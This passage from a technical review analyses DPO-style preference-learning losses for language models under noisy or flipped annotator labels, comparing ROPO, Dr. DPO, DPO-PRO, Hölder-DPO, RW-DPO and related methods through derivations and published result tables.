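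Part of the apparent stability comes from measuring it in probabilities, which change little near 1 even when the margin changes a lot. Flipping labels at a rate of 0.2 reduces ROPO's optimal margin from 3.81 to 2.83. That is 74% of the original margin, compared with 54% for DPO, although ROPO's margin falls by more in absolute terms.

On contested pairs the mixture is less stable than DPO. Close to one half, the equation for the optimum simplifies to

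s − 1/2 ≈ (1 + α/2)(q − 1/2),

so α = 14 stretches a slight preference about eightfold, and stretches the effect of flips by the same factor. With p* = 0.55, a flip rate of 0.2 moves ROPO's optimum from 0.79 to 0.70, while DPO's moves only from 0.55 to 0.53. For the same flip rate, ROPO's probability moves less than DPO's only if p* is above about 0.65 (or, by symmetry, below 0.35).

### What overconfidence costs

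Unlike the sigmoid loss, the mixture does not destroy the information about how strong a preference is. Solving the same equation for q gives

q = [s + αs(1 − s)]/[1 + 2αs(1 − s)],

so a user who needs the recorded preference probability can compute it from the model's. This correction does not change what the model writes, however, and recovering p* from q still requires the flip rate.

Overconfidence can also look like robustness in a test that only counts wins. In the two-response example with p* = 0.8, the best ROPO model writes the better response 99.9% of the time without flips, 99.7% at a flip rate of 0.2 and 95% at 0.4. The corresponding figures for DPO are 94%, 82% and 62%. A judge who always rewards the better response will prefer the ROPO model, even though its probabilities match the annotators' less closely when the labels are clean. DPO with a β of about 0.13 would match ROPO's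 99.7% at a flip rate of 0.2. Liang and colleagues tried β = 0.1 and 0.5 for every method, so an unfavourable β probably doesn't explain all of DPO's disadvantage in their experiments.

Exaggerated margins can reverse an order that DPO gets right. In the earlier four-response example, A is the best response, and annotators compare only A with C, B with D, and D with C. With unlimited clean labels and α = 14, the mixture puts A 8.71 above C and B 9.13 above C, so it ranks B above A. DPO makes this mistake only when labels flip. The mixture's order-preserving property therefore holds for single pairs but not for overlapping ones, even without noise.

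A user of ROPO has to choose α, and the best choice depends on the noise. This is true even though the loss does not contain ε and Nishimori and colleagues describe ROPO as removing the need to know the noise rate. For a pair with p* = 0.8, the α that makes the model's probability correct is 0 without flips, 2.1 at a flip rate of 0.2 and 12.5 at 0.4. At the same flip rate of 0.2, a pair with p* = 0.9 needs an α of 3.7 instead of 2.1, so no single value is right for a whole dataset.

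### Can the loss tell flipped labels from clean ones?

ROPO also uses the loss to decide which pairs to discard, on the principle that a flipped label should have a higher loss than a clean one. Liang and colleagues offer two theorems in support. Each takes one clean and one flipped label, and asks how close the model's preference probabilities must be to their optimum to guarantee that the flipped label has the higher loss. For the sigmoid loss, being within 0.5 is enough. For DPO, the distance must be below

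(1 − 2η)(P₁ + P₂ − 1)/2,

where P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities that honest annotators would give the uncorrupted labels of the two pairs. With both at 0.8, this limit is 0.18 at a flip rate of 0.2 and 0.06 at 0.4. The DPO condition looks much harder to meet.

The comparison is misleading because the two distances are measured from different optima. The sigmoid loss has its optimum at 0 or 1, so being within 0.5 of it means that the model ranks both pairs correctly. The clean label then has a positive margin and the flipped one a negative margin, so the DPO loss separates them too. The DPO loss, the sigmoid loss and their mixture all fall as the margin grows, so for a given model they put the pairs in the same order. A filter that discards the 20% of pairs with the highest loss therefore discards the same pairs whichever loss it uses.

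The two losses can produce different models. Liang and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with human comparisons of their summaries, after flipping some of the preference labels. After training with ROPO, 60% of the fifth of pairs with the highest loss had flipped labels, compared with about 34% after training with DPO. This is good evidence that ROPO training left the model better able to recognise flips, but not that the ROPO loss is a better score for finding them.

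The sigmoid theorem also assumes that every clean label agrees with the majority of honest annotators. On a pair with p* = 0.8 and a flip rate of 0.2, 32% of recorded labels favour the less popular response. Half of those are flipped majority labels, and the other half are honest reports of a minority view. A filter based on the loss cannot distinguish the two kinds, which weakens the hope that the DPO part will protect minorities.

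### Filtering and replacing pairs

ROPO alternates between training the model and selecting the pairs to train on. Liang and colleagues set this up as a single optimisation problem, in which each pair has a weight between 0 and 1 and the weights must add up to a fixed number. For a given model, the solution gives weight 1 to the pairs with the lowest losses and 0 to the rest, because moving weight from a high-loss pair to a low-loss one always lowers the total weighted loss. The main experiments discard 20% of the pairs.

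Discarding a fixed share of the pairs cannot suit every noise rate. Suppose the filter discards 20% of them. If 20% of all labels are flipped and 60% of the discarded pairs are flipped ones, filtering cuts the flip rate among the remaining pairs to 10%, but it also discards correctly labeled pairs that make up 8% of the dataset. If 40% of all labels are flipped, even a perfect filter leaves a flip rate of 25%. Liang and colleagues acknowledge the risk of removing too many or too few pairs and suggest adapting the share to the data.

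Discarding a pair also loses its prompt, which may be important. To compensate, the method samples three new responses to each discarded prompt and pairs each of them with both original responses, always labelling the original as better. It then adds the pair with the lowest loss of these six to the training set. Liang and colleagues call this step rejection sampling. It assumes that responses from the dataset are better than the model's own, which is information the recorded labels do not contain. This assumption may often hold for a weak model, but it is less safe for a model whose responses are already better than those in the dataset.

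### Results of the full method

The 2024 experiments used two base models, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B, and three datasets. The researchers flipped 0%, 20% or 40% of the training labels at random. Two of the datasets, UltraFeedback Binarized and Alpaca Comparison, contain dialogue and have labels derived from GPT-4's scores. For these, GPT-4 compared each trained model's answers to 805 prompts with those of text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. For the third dataset, TL;DR, GPT-4 compared each model's summaries of 500 posts with the summaries marked as better in the dataset.

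| Model and dataset | DPO, 0% | DPO, 20% | DPO, 40% | ROPO, 0% | ROPO, 20% | ROPO, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, UltraFeedback | 90.6% | 86.2% | 82.7% | 91.1% | 88.6% | 87.7% |
| Mistral, Alpaca | 69.8% | 68.3% | 65.8% | 75.4% | 76.3% | 74.0% |
| Mistral, TL;DR | 63.0% | 56.8% | 49.6% | 79.0% | 77.8% | 75.8% |
| Llama, UltraFeedback | 60.5% | 56.2% | 54.0% | 68.9% | 69.4% | 66.7% |
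| Llama, Alpaca | 51.1% | 46.1% | 44.7% | 55.9% | 54.4% | 54.5% |
| Llama, TL;DR | 56.8% | 42.4% | 35.2% | 78.8% | 78.0% | 79.2% |

ROPO beat DPO, IPO, rDPO and cDPO in all 18 comparisons, and its score fell much less as the noise increased. On TL;DR with Llama, flipping 40% of the labels lowered DPO's score by almost 22 points but did not lower ROPO's. Longer training widened the gap. On TL;DR with Mistral and 20% of the labels flipped, DPO fell from 56.8% after one epoch to 48.6% after three, while ROPO rose from 68.8% to 77.8%. The main table uses DPO's first-epoch score in that case, so DPO's later decline does not inflate ROPO's lead.

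Tolerance to the added flips cannot explain ROPO's whole lead, because even without them it was ahead on TL;DR by 16 points with Mistral and 22 with Llama. The researchers infer that the original labels are very noisy. On TL;DR, they found only 57–76% agreement among human annotators, language models and the dataset's labels, which they interpreted as roughly 25–45% noise. However, disagreement overstates error, as it did in the figures from Zheng and colleagues. Noise also doesn't seem to fully explain how early the gap appeared. With Llama and no added flips, ROPO scored 74% after one epoch, compared with 49% for DPO. The extra pairs from rejection sampling may have contributed, since they push the model towards the style of the dataset's summaries, and the judge compared the model's output with those same summaries.

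Liang and colleagues attribute the weak results of rDPO partly to the difficulty of knowing the noise rate. But they chose ε separately for each dataset and noise level, from a set of values that included 0.2 and 0.4, the true rates of the added flips. On UltraFeedback with Mistral and 40% flips, rDPO still scored only 0.6 points above DPO. Even 0.4 may have been slightly too low, since noise already in the data would raise the total rate. But underestimating ε is safer than overestimating it, so not knowing ε explains at most part of the weak results.

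In the abstract of the 2025 ICML version, Liang and colleagues report that ROPO also outperformed all baselines under "four practical noise settings", which the abstract does not name, and that its advantage grows with the noise rate. The 2024 figures mostly fit that pattern. ROPO's lead over DPO grew with each increase in the noise rate in five of the six rows above. The exception was Llama on UltraFeedback, where the lead fell from 13.3 to 12.7 points.

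### How much the loss contributes

The researchers ran an ablation with Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback, adding the components one at a time. It gives the best indication of how much the loss itself contributes.

| Training method | 0% flips | 20% flips | 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 90.60% | 86.21% | 82.67% |
| ROPO's loss only | 89.19% | 87.58% | 86.34% |
| Loss and filtering | 89.44% | 88.20% | 88.07% |
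| Loss, filtering and rejection sampling | 91.06% | 88.63% | 87.70% |

Changing the loss lowered performance by 1.4 points without added noise, but raised it by 1.4 points with 20% of labels flipped and by 3.7 points with 40% flipped. One would expect this from a loss that learns somewhat less from clean labels but partly tolerates noisy ones. At 40% flips, the change of loss accounts for nearly three quarters of the full method's five-point advantage.

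Liang and colleagues conclude that every component helps and that filtering is the most effective, but neither claim fits the figures well. Filtering added 0.3, 0.6 and 1.7 points at 0%, 20% and 40% noise, and was not the largest contributor at any level. Rejection sampling contributed most at 0%, where it added 1.6 points, and the loss contributed most at 20% and 40%. Rejection sampling lowered the score by 0.4 points at 40%, and filtering was the only component that never lowered it. The order of the steps also matters, because filtering might have added more if combined with the plain DPO loss. The table has no row for that combination.

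These differences are small relative to the uncertainty. With 805 prompts, sampling error alone gives the difference between two win rates a standard error of about 1.6 to 1.8 points, assuming the two sets of judgements are independent. The true standard error is probably smaller because both models were compared on the same prompts. The loss's gain at 40% is about two standard errors, while every other step in the table is around one or less. The table does not show how much results vary between training runs.

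The 1.4-point deficit at 0% may reflect the training recipe rather than the loss, because DPO's 90.60% is the published score of Zephyr-7B-β, which another team trained with its own recipe. The same problem affects DPO's apparent drop between 0% and 20%. It doesn't affect the comparisons at 20% and 40%, or the 2.9-point drop in the score for ROPO's loss between 0% and 40%.

The ablation also covers the setting where the full method had its smallest lead, so it cannot show how much of the 26-point gap on TL;DR with Mistral, or the 44-point gap with Llama, came from the loss. The pure sigmoid loss led DPO by 3 to 5 points in the UltraFeedback experiment by Nishimori and colleagues, which suggests that changing the loss alone would produce a much smaller gap, though that experiment used a different task and only one epoch.

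Liang and colleagues also tried α at 6, 14 and 30, and found that it made little difference overall. Smaller values did somewhat better on dialogue, which they attribute to more varied answers, and larger ones on summarisation, which they consider more objective and more sensitive to noise. As α increases from 6 to 30, the coefficient of the sigmoid part rises only from 2.9 to 3.7, while that of the DPO part falls from 0.49 to 0.12, so in practice α controls how much of the DPO loss remains.

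### The cDPO baseline

ROPO's largest leads on UltraFeedback with Mistral are over cDPO, which scored 76.3%, 63.6% and 58.9% at the three noise levels, 14 to 24 points below DPO. The formula for cDPO in the 2024 paper swaps the two weights. It gives weight ε to the recorded label and 1 − ε to the opposite one, with ε below one half, so training with it would teach the model to prefer the response labelled worse. For example, with ε = 0.1 and unanimous clean labels, the optimal preference probability for the better response would be 0.1.

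The paper's proof that cDPO is not noise-tolerant uses the same formula. The conclusion still holds, because swapping ε and 1 − ε does not affect the argument. With either formula, label flips leave the optimum unchanged only at ε = 0.5, where the optimal margin is zero and the model learns no preference.

If the experiments had used the swapped formula, cDPO should have improved as the noise increased, because flipping labels would partly undo the reversal. If honest annotators all agreed and ε were 0.4, the least harmful value the researchers tried, the optimal probability for the better response would rise from 0.40 without flips to 0.44 with 20% of labels flipped and 0.48 with 40%. Instead, cDPO's score fell between 0% and 40% flips in five of the six combinations of model and dataset, and stayed level in the sixth. With Llama, cDPO also matched or beat DPO in six of nine comparisons,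 which a model trained on reversed preferences would be unlikely to do. The swap is therefore more likely a printing error than a fault in the experiments.

Low scores alone would not be conclusive, because correctly weighted smoothing also trailed DPO by 2 to 5 points in the two-epoch experiments by Luo and colleagues. A deficit of 14 to 24 points is much larger, and the cause of the result with Mistral on UltraFeedback remains unclear.

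cDPO also came last in a comparison by Afzali, Afsharrad and colleagues (2025), in *One Goal, Many Challenges*. They trained Llama-2-7B on UltraFeedback with artificial noise that favoured longer responses. At a noise rate of 30%, cDPO had a win rate of 33.5%, compared with 36.2% for DPO and 57.0% for rDPO, and at 50% it had 29.4%, compared with 35.5% and 58.3%. The cDPO formula in their appendix also appears to begin with weight ε on the recorded label. The test used only 150 prompts, so the difference from DPO is within sampling error at 30% noise and not clearly outside it at 50%. Anyone citing either set of cDPO scores as evidence against label smoothing should first check the weights in the code.

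## Down-weighting pairs that the model finds implausible

ROPO gives every label some weight, however low a probability the model assigns it, while other methods let the weight fall to zero. These other methods follow robust statistics in treating bad observations as outliers and limiting how much any one of them can affect the result. In preference learning, a label counts as an outlier if the model assigns it a low probability, so these methods are only as reliable as the model's predictions.

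### Bounded and redescending influence

A single extreme measurement can move the mean of a sample by any amount, but it moves the median only slightly. Statisticians measure this sensitivity with an influence function, the rate at which the fitted parameters change as a small share of bad data enters a clean dataset.

Let t be the share of flipped pairs, and let G_clean and G_flip be the average gradients of the loss on clean and flipped pairs. The best parameters θ satisfy

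(1 − t)G_clean(θ) + tG_flip(θ) = 0.

Differentiating at t = 0, where G_clean is zero, gives

dθ/dt = −H⁻¹G_flip(θ),

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the clean loss. H does not depend on the flipped pairs. If the gradients of the model's log-probabilities are bounded, a flipped pair's influence therefore depends on its gradient weight.

As the model becomes more certain that a label is wrong, the label's weight grows without limit under IPO. It approaches 1 under DPO, 1 − ε under cDPO and (1 − ε)/(1 − 2ε) under rDPO, so these three losses bound the label's influence. Under the sigmoid loss, the weight falls to zero, which makes the loss redescending. *Affine Invariant Divergences associated with Composite Scores and its Applications* (2013) notes that the estimator with the smallest bound on its influence need not redescend, and vice versa.

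A redescending loss may not be fully noise-tolerant either. The influence function describes the effect of only the first few bad labels, and redescending reduces that effect only for the labels that the model's predictions contradict most strongly. Flipped labels on pairs with moderate margins can still move the optimum.

### How Dr. DPO weights pairs

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, proposed Dr. DPO, which chooses a weight for each pair during training. Let ℓ_i be the DPO loss on pair i and v_i its weight, with the weights averaging 1. Training minimises the average of

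v_iℓ_i + β′v_i log v_i.

The second term penalises unequal weights, and β′, which is separate from DPO's β, sets its strength. For a fixed model, setting the derivative to zero shows that v_i is proportional to exp(−ℓ_i/β′). Substituting these weights back gives the Dr. DPO loss:

−β′ log(average of exp(−ℓ_i/β′)).

At the default β′ = 1, a pair with a loss of 3 has about 1/18 of the weight of a pair with a loss of 0.1. This weight multiplies DPO's own gradient weight, which is 10 times as large for the first pair, so the first pair's combined weight is 0.55 times that of the second.

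At the default β′ = 1, Dr. DPO's loss is the negative logarithm of the average probability that the model assigns to the recorded labels, because exp(−ℓ) equals σ(m). Minimising this loss over a whole dataset is the same as minimising the average sigmoid loss. Dr. DPO is therefore fully noise-tolerant at this setting, and like the sigmoid loss it treats a 51% preference as certain. When β′ is above 1, the optimal margin is finite and equals DPO's multiplied by β′/(β′ − 1).

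In practice, training computes the average within each batch. With a batch of one pair, the logarithm and exponential cancel, and Dr. DPO becomes plain DPO. Dr. DPO's noise tolerance therefore depends on the batch size.

### Best case and worst case

"Distributionally robust" usually means prepared for the worst case. The standard method trains the model on whichever reweighting of the data, within some distance of the original, gives the highest loss. If a KL penalty measures that distance, the weights are proportional to exp(+ℓ/β′), so at β′ = 1 the pair with a loss of 3 would have 18 times the weight of the other.

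Dr. DPO gives less weight to pairs with high loss, whereas the usual worst-case reweighting gives them more. The difference comes from a change of sign. Wu and colleagues choose the weights that maximise the log-likelihood, which is higher for a better fit, instead of the loss, so they get the most favourable reweighting. In their toy example, two pairs have losses of 0.1 and 1.0, and with β′ = 0.1 their weights are about 2 and 0. They call this a worst-case distribution, although it removes almost all of the larger loss.

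They also state a theorem that bounds the loss under a reweighted distribution by the Dr. DPO loss plus a term that vanishes with more data. This bound cannot hold for every distribution within the allowed distance. The original dataset is one such distribution, and its average loss is always at least as high as the Dr. DPO loss. In the toy example, the average loss is 0.55 and the Dr. DPO loss is 0.17.

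Other methods prepare for the worst case. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) guards against shifts in users' preferences, and *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) guards against shifts in the prompts. Both aims can justify giving more weight to high losses, but if a loss is high because the label was flipped, the extra weight makes the damage worse.

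Wu and colleagues tested Dr. DPO on Anthropic-HH with Pythia-2.8B, a small open model. In the table, accuracy is the share of test pairs that the model ranks the same way as the dataset, and win rate is how often GPT-4 preferred the model's response to the one the dataset marks as better.

| Loss | Accuracy, no added flips | Accuracy, 20% flips | Accuracy, 40% flips | Win rate, no added flips | Win rate, 40% flips |
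|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.6% | 61.3% | 55.2% | 54.4% | 49.0% |
| cDPO | 63.5% | 61.5% | 55.3% | 51.5% | 45.7% |
| rDPO | 64.4% | 62.5% | 57.1% | 52.2% | 53.5% |
| Dr. DPO | 66.2% | 64.2% | 58.8% | 56.7% | 61.7% |

Dr. DPO leads in every column, but it already has most of its accuracy lead before any labels are flipped. As the share of flipped labels rises from 0% to 40%, its accuracy falls by 7.4 points, compared with 8.4 for DPO. Wu and colleagues take the initial lead as a sign that the dataset already contained noise. Dr. DPO's win rate rose by five points when they flipped 40% of the labels. Noise tolerance cannot explain an increase, so the win rates probably vary a good deal by chance.

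### DPO-PRO and doubt about the label

A worst-case method can avoid amplifying outliers if it varies only the label probability and leaves the prompts and responses alone. Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, did this with DPO-PRO. It needs an estimate q of how often annotators prefer the first response, for example from several votes or repeated queries to an AI judge. It then assumes that the true value p is the least favourable one for the current model that satisfies

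(p − q)² ≤ ρq(1 − q),

where ρ sets the degree of caution. When the model favours the first response, that value is q − √(ρq(1 − q)), or zero if this is negative.

Since ℓ(−m) − ℓ(m) = m, the result is the DPO loss plus a penalty of √(ρq(1 − q)) times the size of the margin, as long as p stays between 0 and 1. The penalty is largest for evenly divided votes and zero for unanimous ones. With ρ = 0.1 and q = 0.80, it lowers the optimal preference probability from 0.80 to 0.67. At the same ρ, the optimal margin is zero for any q between about 0.35 and 0.65, whereas Dr. DPO would push the preference probability to 0 or 1 on most of those pairs.

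With one label per pair, q is 0 or 1 and DPO-PRO becomes plain DPO. Kim and colleagues suggest smoothing such labels before applying DPO-PRO. A related method, *TPO* (2026), uses the worst case over single binary labels and obtains a finite target margin that shrinks as the allowed uncertainty ρ grows. If ρ is the largest probability that the label is wrong, the worst-case loss at positive margins is (1 − ρ)ℓ(m) + ρℓ(−m), which is the cDPO loss, or DPO with label smoothing.

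Kim and colleagues trained Phi-3-mini on UltraFeedback and used a reward model both to define the true preferences and to score the results. These are the win rates against the dataset's preferred responses:

| Loss | No noise | Flip rate 0.3 | Flip rate 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 29.8% | 28.2% | 21.8% |
| Dr. DPO | 29.4% | 29.1% | 21.4% |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.008 | 32.6% | 27.8% | 22.0% |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.1 | 27.2% | 27.0% | 24.1% |

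They write that DPO-PRO beat the other methods on this measure at every noise level, but it came last at a flip rate of 0.3. Its advantage at 0.6 is not evidence of noise tolerance, because most labels are wrong at that rate and a method does better by learning less. There, q always lies between 0.4 and 0.6, so with ρ = 0.1 the optimal margin is zero on every pair and the best DPO-PRO model is the unchanged starting model.

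### The Hölder-DPO loss

Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, aimed for a redescending loss from the outset. They replaced the KL divergence behind DPO with the density power divergence, a member of the Hölder family, which gives little weight to observations that the model considers improbable. The loss they compute for each pair is

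L(m) = −(1 + γ)σ(m)^γ + γσ(m)^(1+γ),

with γ = 2 in most experiments. Differentiating gives a gradient weight of

γ(1 + γ) · σ(m)^γ · σ(−m)².

As the model becomes increasingly certain that a label is wrong, σ(m) approaches zero, and so does the pair's weight. If the log-probability gradients are bounded, the pair's influence also approaches zero, so the loss redescends. Fujisawa and colleagues' proof has the same structure, but it starts from the exact divergence and sets aside terms that do not depend on the flipped pairs. *Affine Invariant Divergences* points out that the density power score does not redescend under the normal distribution, so such terms can matter. They cause no difficulty for the computed loss because it is a plain average over pairs, so the influence formula above applies directly.

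The next table compares the weights, scaled so that each is 1 at a margin of zero.

| Loss | m = 4 | m = 2 | m = 0 | m = −2 | m = −4 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.04 | 0.24 | 1 | 1.76 | 1.96 | 2 |
| Dr. DPO, β′ = 1 | 0.07 | 0.42 | 1 | 0.42 | 0.07 | 0 |
| Hölder-DPO, γ = 2 | 0.005 | 0.18 | 1 | 0.18 | 0.005 | 0 |

Fujisawa and colleagues claim that no earlier method, including Dr. DPO, redescends. In analyzing Dr. DPO, they divide a flipped pair's weight by the average over flipped pairs alone, so the weight cannot vanish when all of them are equally implausible. The actual loss divides by the average over the whole dataset, so Dr. DPO does redescend, at least in large batches.

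The symmetry in the last row of the table is exact. At γ = 2, the losses at m and −m always sum to −1, so Hölder-DPO is a symmetric loss. Symmetry makes it fully tolerant of uniform flips, but also means that its optimum does not reflect how strong a preference is. At γ = 1, the loss is (1 − σ(m))² minus a constant. This loss still redescends, but its optimum on a single pair is σ(m) = q, the same as DPO's, so flips move it just as far. The tolerance at γ = 2 therefore comes from symmetry, not from the redescending property that the paper emphasises. The paper's ablation fits this explanation. With 40% of labels flipped in a film-review task, the average reward was 0.90 at γ = 1 and 0.94 at γ = 2.

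### Estimating the share of bad labels

Hölder-DPO also estimates the fraction of labels that are wrong. The method comes from *Robust Estimation under Heavy Contamination using Enlarged Models* (2013), which multiplies the model's probabilities by a factor ξ and fits ξ along with the model. If the bad data barely affect the fit, ξ should be close to the fraction of clean data, so 1 − ξ estimates the contaminated fraction. *Generalised Robust Bayes for Joint Inference of Model and Contamination* (2026) develops the same idea for Bayesian statistics.

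In Hölder-DPO the formula simplifies to

ξ = (mean of σ) · (mean of σ^γ)/(mean of σ^(1+γ)),

where σ is the model's probability for each recorded label. If the model gives every clean label the same probability and every flipped one a probability of zero, ξ is exactly the clean share. The formula also treats any other variation in the probabilities as contamination. Suppose that no labels are flipped, and that the model correctly assigns a probability of 0.95 to half of them and 0.5 to the other half, which belong to contested pairs. With γ = 2, the estimated share of bad labels is 15%.

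The theory assumes that a good model gives flipped labels almost no probability. But for a pair with p* = 0.8, even a perfect model gives 0.2 to the less popular response, and some flips change a clean label for that response into a label for the more popular one, which the model gives 0.8. On average, σ² is 0.16 for flipped labels and 0.52 for clean ones, so the flipped labels are not negligible.

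On Anthropic-HH without added flips, the estimated noise rate was about 25%. This matches the share of labels that Yeh and colleagues reversed when they rejudged a sample, but the match is weak support for the estimate because the method's results varied widely in the film-review task. The true rate there was 40%, while γ = 2 gave an estimate of 24% and other settings gave 25% to 44%. Fujisawa and colleagues also inspected pairs that the method flagged in Anthropic-HH, and found many in which the model should have refused but both responses gave the requested information. Such pairs are more like contested pairs than pairs mislabelled by accident.

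### Hölder-DPO's results

In the same film-review task, at a 40% flip rate, the method flagged about 2,400 of the 10,000 training pairs. Of these, 93% had flipped labels, so the method found roughly 55% of all flips.

Detection of reversed labels was nearly perfect with two small models on Golden HH, a cleaned version of Anthropic-HH. The task is easier on that dataset because GPT-4 wrote the responses marked as better, so a model that has learned to recognise GPT-4's style can spot a reversed label without judging the content.

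Two larger models, trained on the multilingual dataset OASST1 with 40% of the labels flipped, gave these win rates according to GPT-4:

| Loss | Ministral-8B | NeMo-12B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 58.0% | 60.2% |
| rDPO | 57.4% | 59.9% |
| Dr. DPO | 60.6% | 62.0% |
| Hölder-DPO | 63.1% | 64.7% |

Hölder-DPO scores about five points higher than DPO and 2.5 to 3 points higher than Dr. DPO. But when Fujisawa and colleagues removed the flagged pairs from Anthropic-HH, DPO and Dr. DPO trained on the cleaned data did better than Hölder-DPO trained on the original data. Hölder-DPO may therefore be more useful for filtering data than as a training loss.

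### Giving each pair its own parameter

R3M, a 2024 method by Bukharin and colleagues, assumes that bad labels are sparse outliers. As Luo and colleagues describe it, R3M adds an adjustable shift δ to each pair's margin and penalises its size, which suggests a loss of the form ℓ(m + δ) + λ|δ|. Minimising over δ caps each pair's gradient weight at λ, because δ stays at zero if the weight is below λ and otherwise grows until the weight equals λ. With λ = 0.6, for example, a label at a margin of −4 has a weight of 0.6 instead of 0.98.

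This is winsorising, which replaces extreme values with a limit. A DPO loss winsorised this way is bounded but does not redescend. Luo and colleagues add that R3M's theory requires the share of bad labels to shrink towards zero as the dataset grows, which there is no reason to expect in real datasets.

Their own method, RW-DPO, gives each pair a reliability w between 0 and 1. The probability of the recorded label becomes

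wσ(m) + (1 − w)σ(−m),

so w = 1 gives DPO, w = 1/2 makes the label uninformative, and w = 0 reverses it. A penalty keeps w at exactly 1 unless the model contradicts the label by more than a set threshold. Even a modest drop has a large effect. At a margin of −2, lowering w from 1 to 0.73 reduces the gradient weight from 0.88 to 0.15.

The RW-DPO paper gives a limit on how well any such method can identify flipped labels. Suppose the true margins are known, half of all labels are flipped, and each pair has one label. For a pair with margin m, the best possible guess about whether its label is flipped is wrong with probability 1/(1 + e^|m|), which is 12% at a margin of 2. Finding every flip in a dataset of n pairs requires margins of about log n, or 9.9 for 20,000 pairs, and few preferences are that clear. In tests with 10–30% of labels flipped, Luo and colleagues report that RW-DPO's win rate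 did not fall as the flip rate rose and was higher than that of DPO on clean labels. Recovering the clean labels would at best match DPO on clean labels, so the reweighting must also change training in some other way.

Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels*, let a small network learn the weights. If labels for the first response have weight g⁺ and labels for the second have weight g⁻, the optimal margin on a pair is

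log(q/(1 − q)) + log(g⁺/g⁻).

The right ratio of weights cancels the noise, and for p* = 0.8 and a flip rate of 0.2, that ratio is 1.88. Qu and colleagues prove that training finds such ratios if an outer loop adjusts the weights to minimise the loss under clean preferences. They report that their method outperforms several DPO variants on TL;DR and Anthropic-HH, mainly at medium and high noise rates.

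These methods all give each pair a single weight. *PORT* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) instead weights individual tokens, because a rejected response may still contain correct steps. Like the other methods, it bases its weights on the model's own probabilities.

### A rare correct label and a common flipped one

A correct label can also have a high loss, if it belongs to a kind of prompt that the model has hardly seen.

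Suppose most prompts are everyday questions, for which annotators prefer the more detailed response. A few concern emergencies, for which they prefer the brief one. For every 100 everyday pairs, 10 of which have flipped labels, there is one correctly labeled emergency pair. The model has one parameter for how much it rewards detail in general and another for how much it reduces that reward in emergencies. Both start at zero, and training uses plain gradient descent.

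Under DPO, the everyday margin soon settles at about 2.1. The emergency pairs then have margins near −2.1 and weights of almost 0.9, so they keep raising the second parameter until the model ranks them correctly. By that time, a model trained with the sigmoid loss has an everyday margin of about 5.4, and its emergency margins are almost as far below zero. The emergency labels then have weights of about 0.005, so they hardly change the model. The sigmoid loss is lowest when the model ranks these pairs correctly, but gradient descent would take impractically long to get there. Dr. DPO at β′ = 1 follows the same path as the sigmoid loss if each batch contains the whole dataset. An optimiser that rescales gradients could weaken the effect.

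At this point an emergency label and a flipped everyday label have nearly the same loss, so no weight based on the loss can separate them. If a filter removed every label the model strongly contradicts, 10 of every 11 labels it removed would be flipped ones, a precision of 91%, but it would also remove every emergency pair. High precision on random flips, as in the Hölder-DPO experiments, is therefore little evidence of what happens to rare prompts.

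Fujisawa and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. They assume that the majority view in the dataset is the target and that departures from it are noise. They consider this reasonable for removing toxicity or following instructions, but not for forming opinions. Where minority views matter, they recommend distributionally robust methods that protect under-represented groups. Those methods give more weight to groups with high losses, so they would also give more weight to any flipped labels in those groups.

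### How a model can confirm its own mistakes

Down-weighting can also reinforce an error on a common kind of pair. Take a pair whose recorded labels favour the first response with probability q above one half, and suppose that the model wrongly favours the second. The labels for the first response are more numerous, but the model finds them implausible. Under Dr. DPO with β′ below 1, their total push is smaller than that of the minority whenever the margin in favour of the first response is below

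−(β′/(1 − β′)) · log(q/(1 − q)).

With q = 0.68 and β′ = 0.5, the threshold is −0.75. A model that starts below this threshold moves further from the right answer, even though 68% of the labels favor that answer. At β′ = 0.1, the value in Wu and colleagues' toy example, the threshold is −0.08, so almost any early error can become permanent. They found that lower values of β′ worked better at higher noise rates, where early errors are also most likely.

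Hölder-DPO has a similar threshold when γ is above 2. At γ = 4 and q = 0.68, the threshold is −0.38. At γ = 2, and for Dr. DPO at β′ = 1, the average update is always in the right direction but corrects large errors slowly. Raising a single margin from −4 to 0 takes about 43 times as many steps with Hölder-DPO at γ = 2 as with DPO, if both losses have the same weight at zero margin.

The same danger is easier to see in RW-DPO, because reversing every label and replacing every w with 1 − w leaves its objective unchanged. Luo and colleagues therefore start from an ordinary DPO model, which treats the labels as correct. They observe that down-weighting makes margins grow at each refit, so a fixed threshold would flag more and more pairs. To prevent this, they divide the margins by a robust measure of their spread. Their proof that the method finds the flipped labels assumes a linear model whose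 first fit points in the right direction, and a shared bias could violate that assumption.

Clean labels in the outer loop, as in Qu and colleagues' theorem, would provide an independent check, but they are expensive, so the practical method uses a consistency test instead. It translates each prompt from English into Chinese and back, and rewards weights that lead the model to rank the two responses the same way for both versions of the prompt. The theorem does not cover this replacement, and a model that always ranks the longer response higher would pass the test easily.

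## Noise that varies between pairs, and disagreement that is not error

Most guarantees so far assume that every label is equally likely to flip. This simplifies the algebra, but few real errors fit this assumption. Annotators make more mistakes when the responses are similar in quality, and a shared bias, such as a preference for long answers, pushes labels in one direction.

### A low average can hide a high local rate

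Extra labelling errors on close pairs are the milder problem. If p* is 0.6 and 40% of labels flip, the recorded labels still favour the better response 52% of the time. The ranking of the two responses stays the same, but detecting it takes about 25 times as many labels as it would without flips.

A shared bias can do more damage. Suppose one response has a reward 1 higher than the other, but annotators also add 2 to the reward of the longer response. Without the bias, they would choose the better response 73% of the time. With it, they choose the better response only 27% of the time if it is shorter, as if every label had flipped, and 95% of the time if it is longer. No flip rate can produce 95%, because flips can only move the share from 73% towards 27%.

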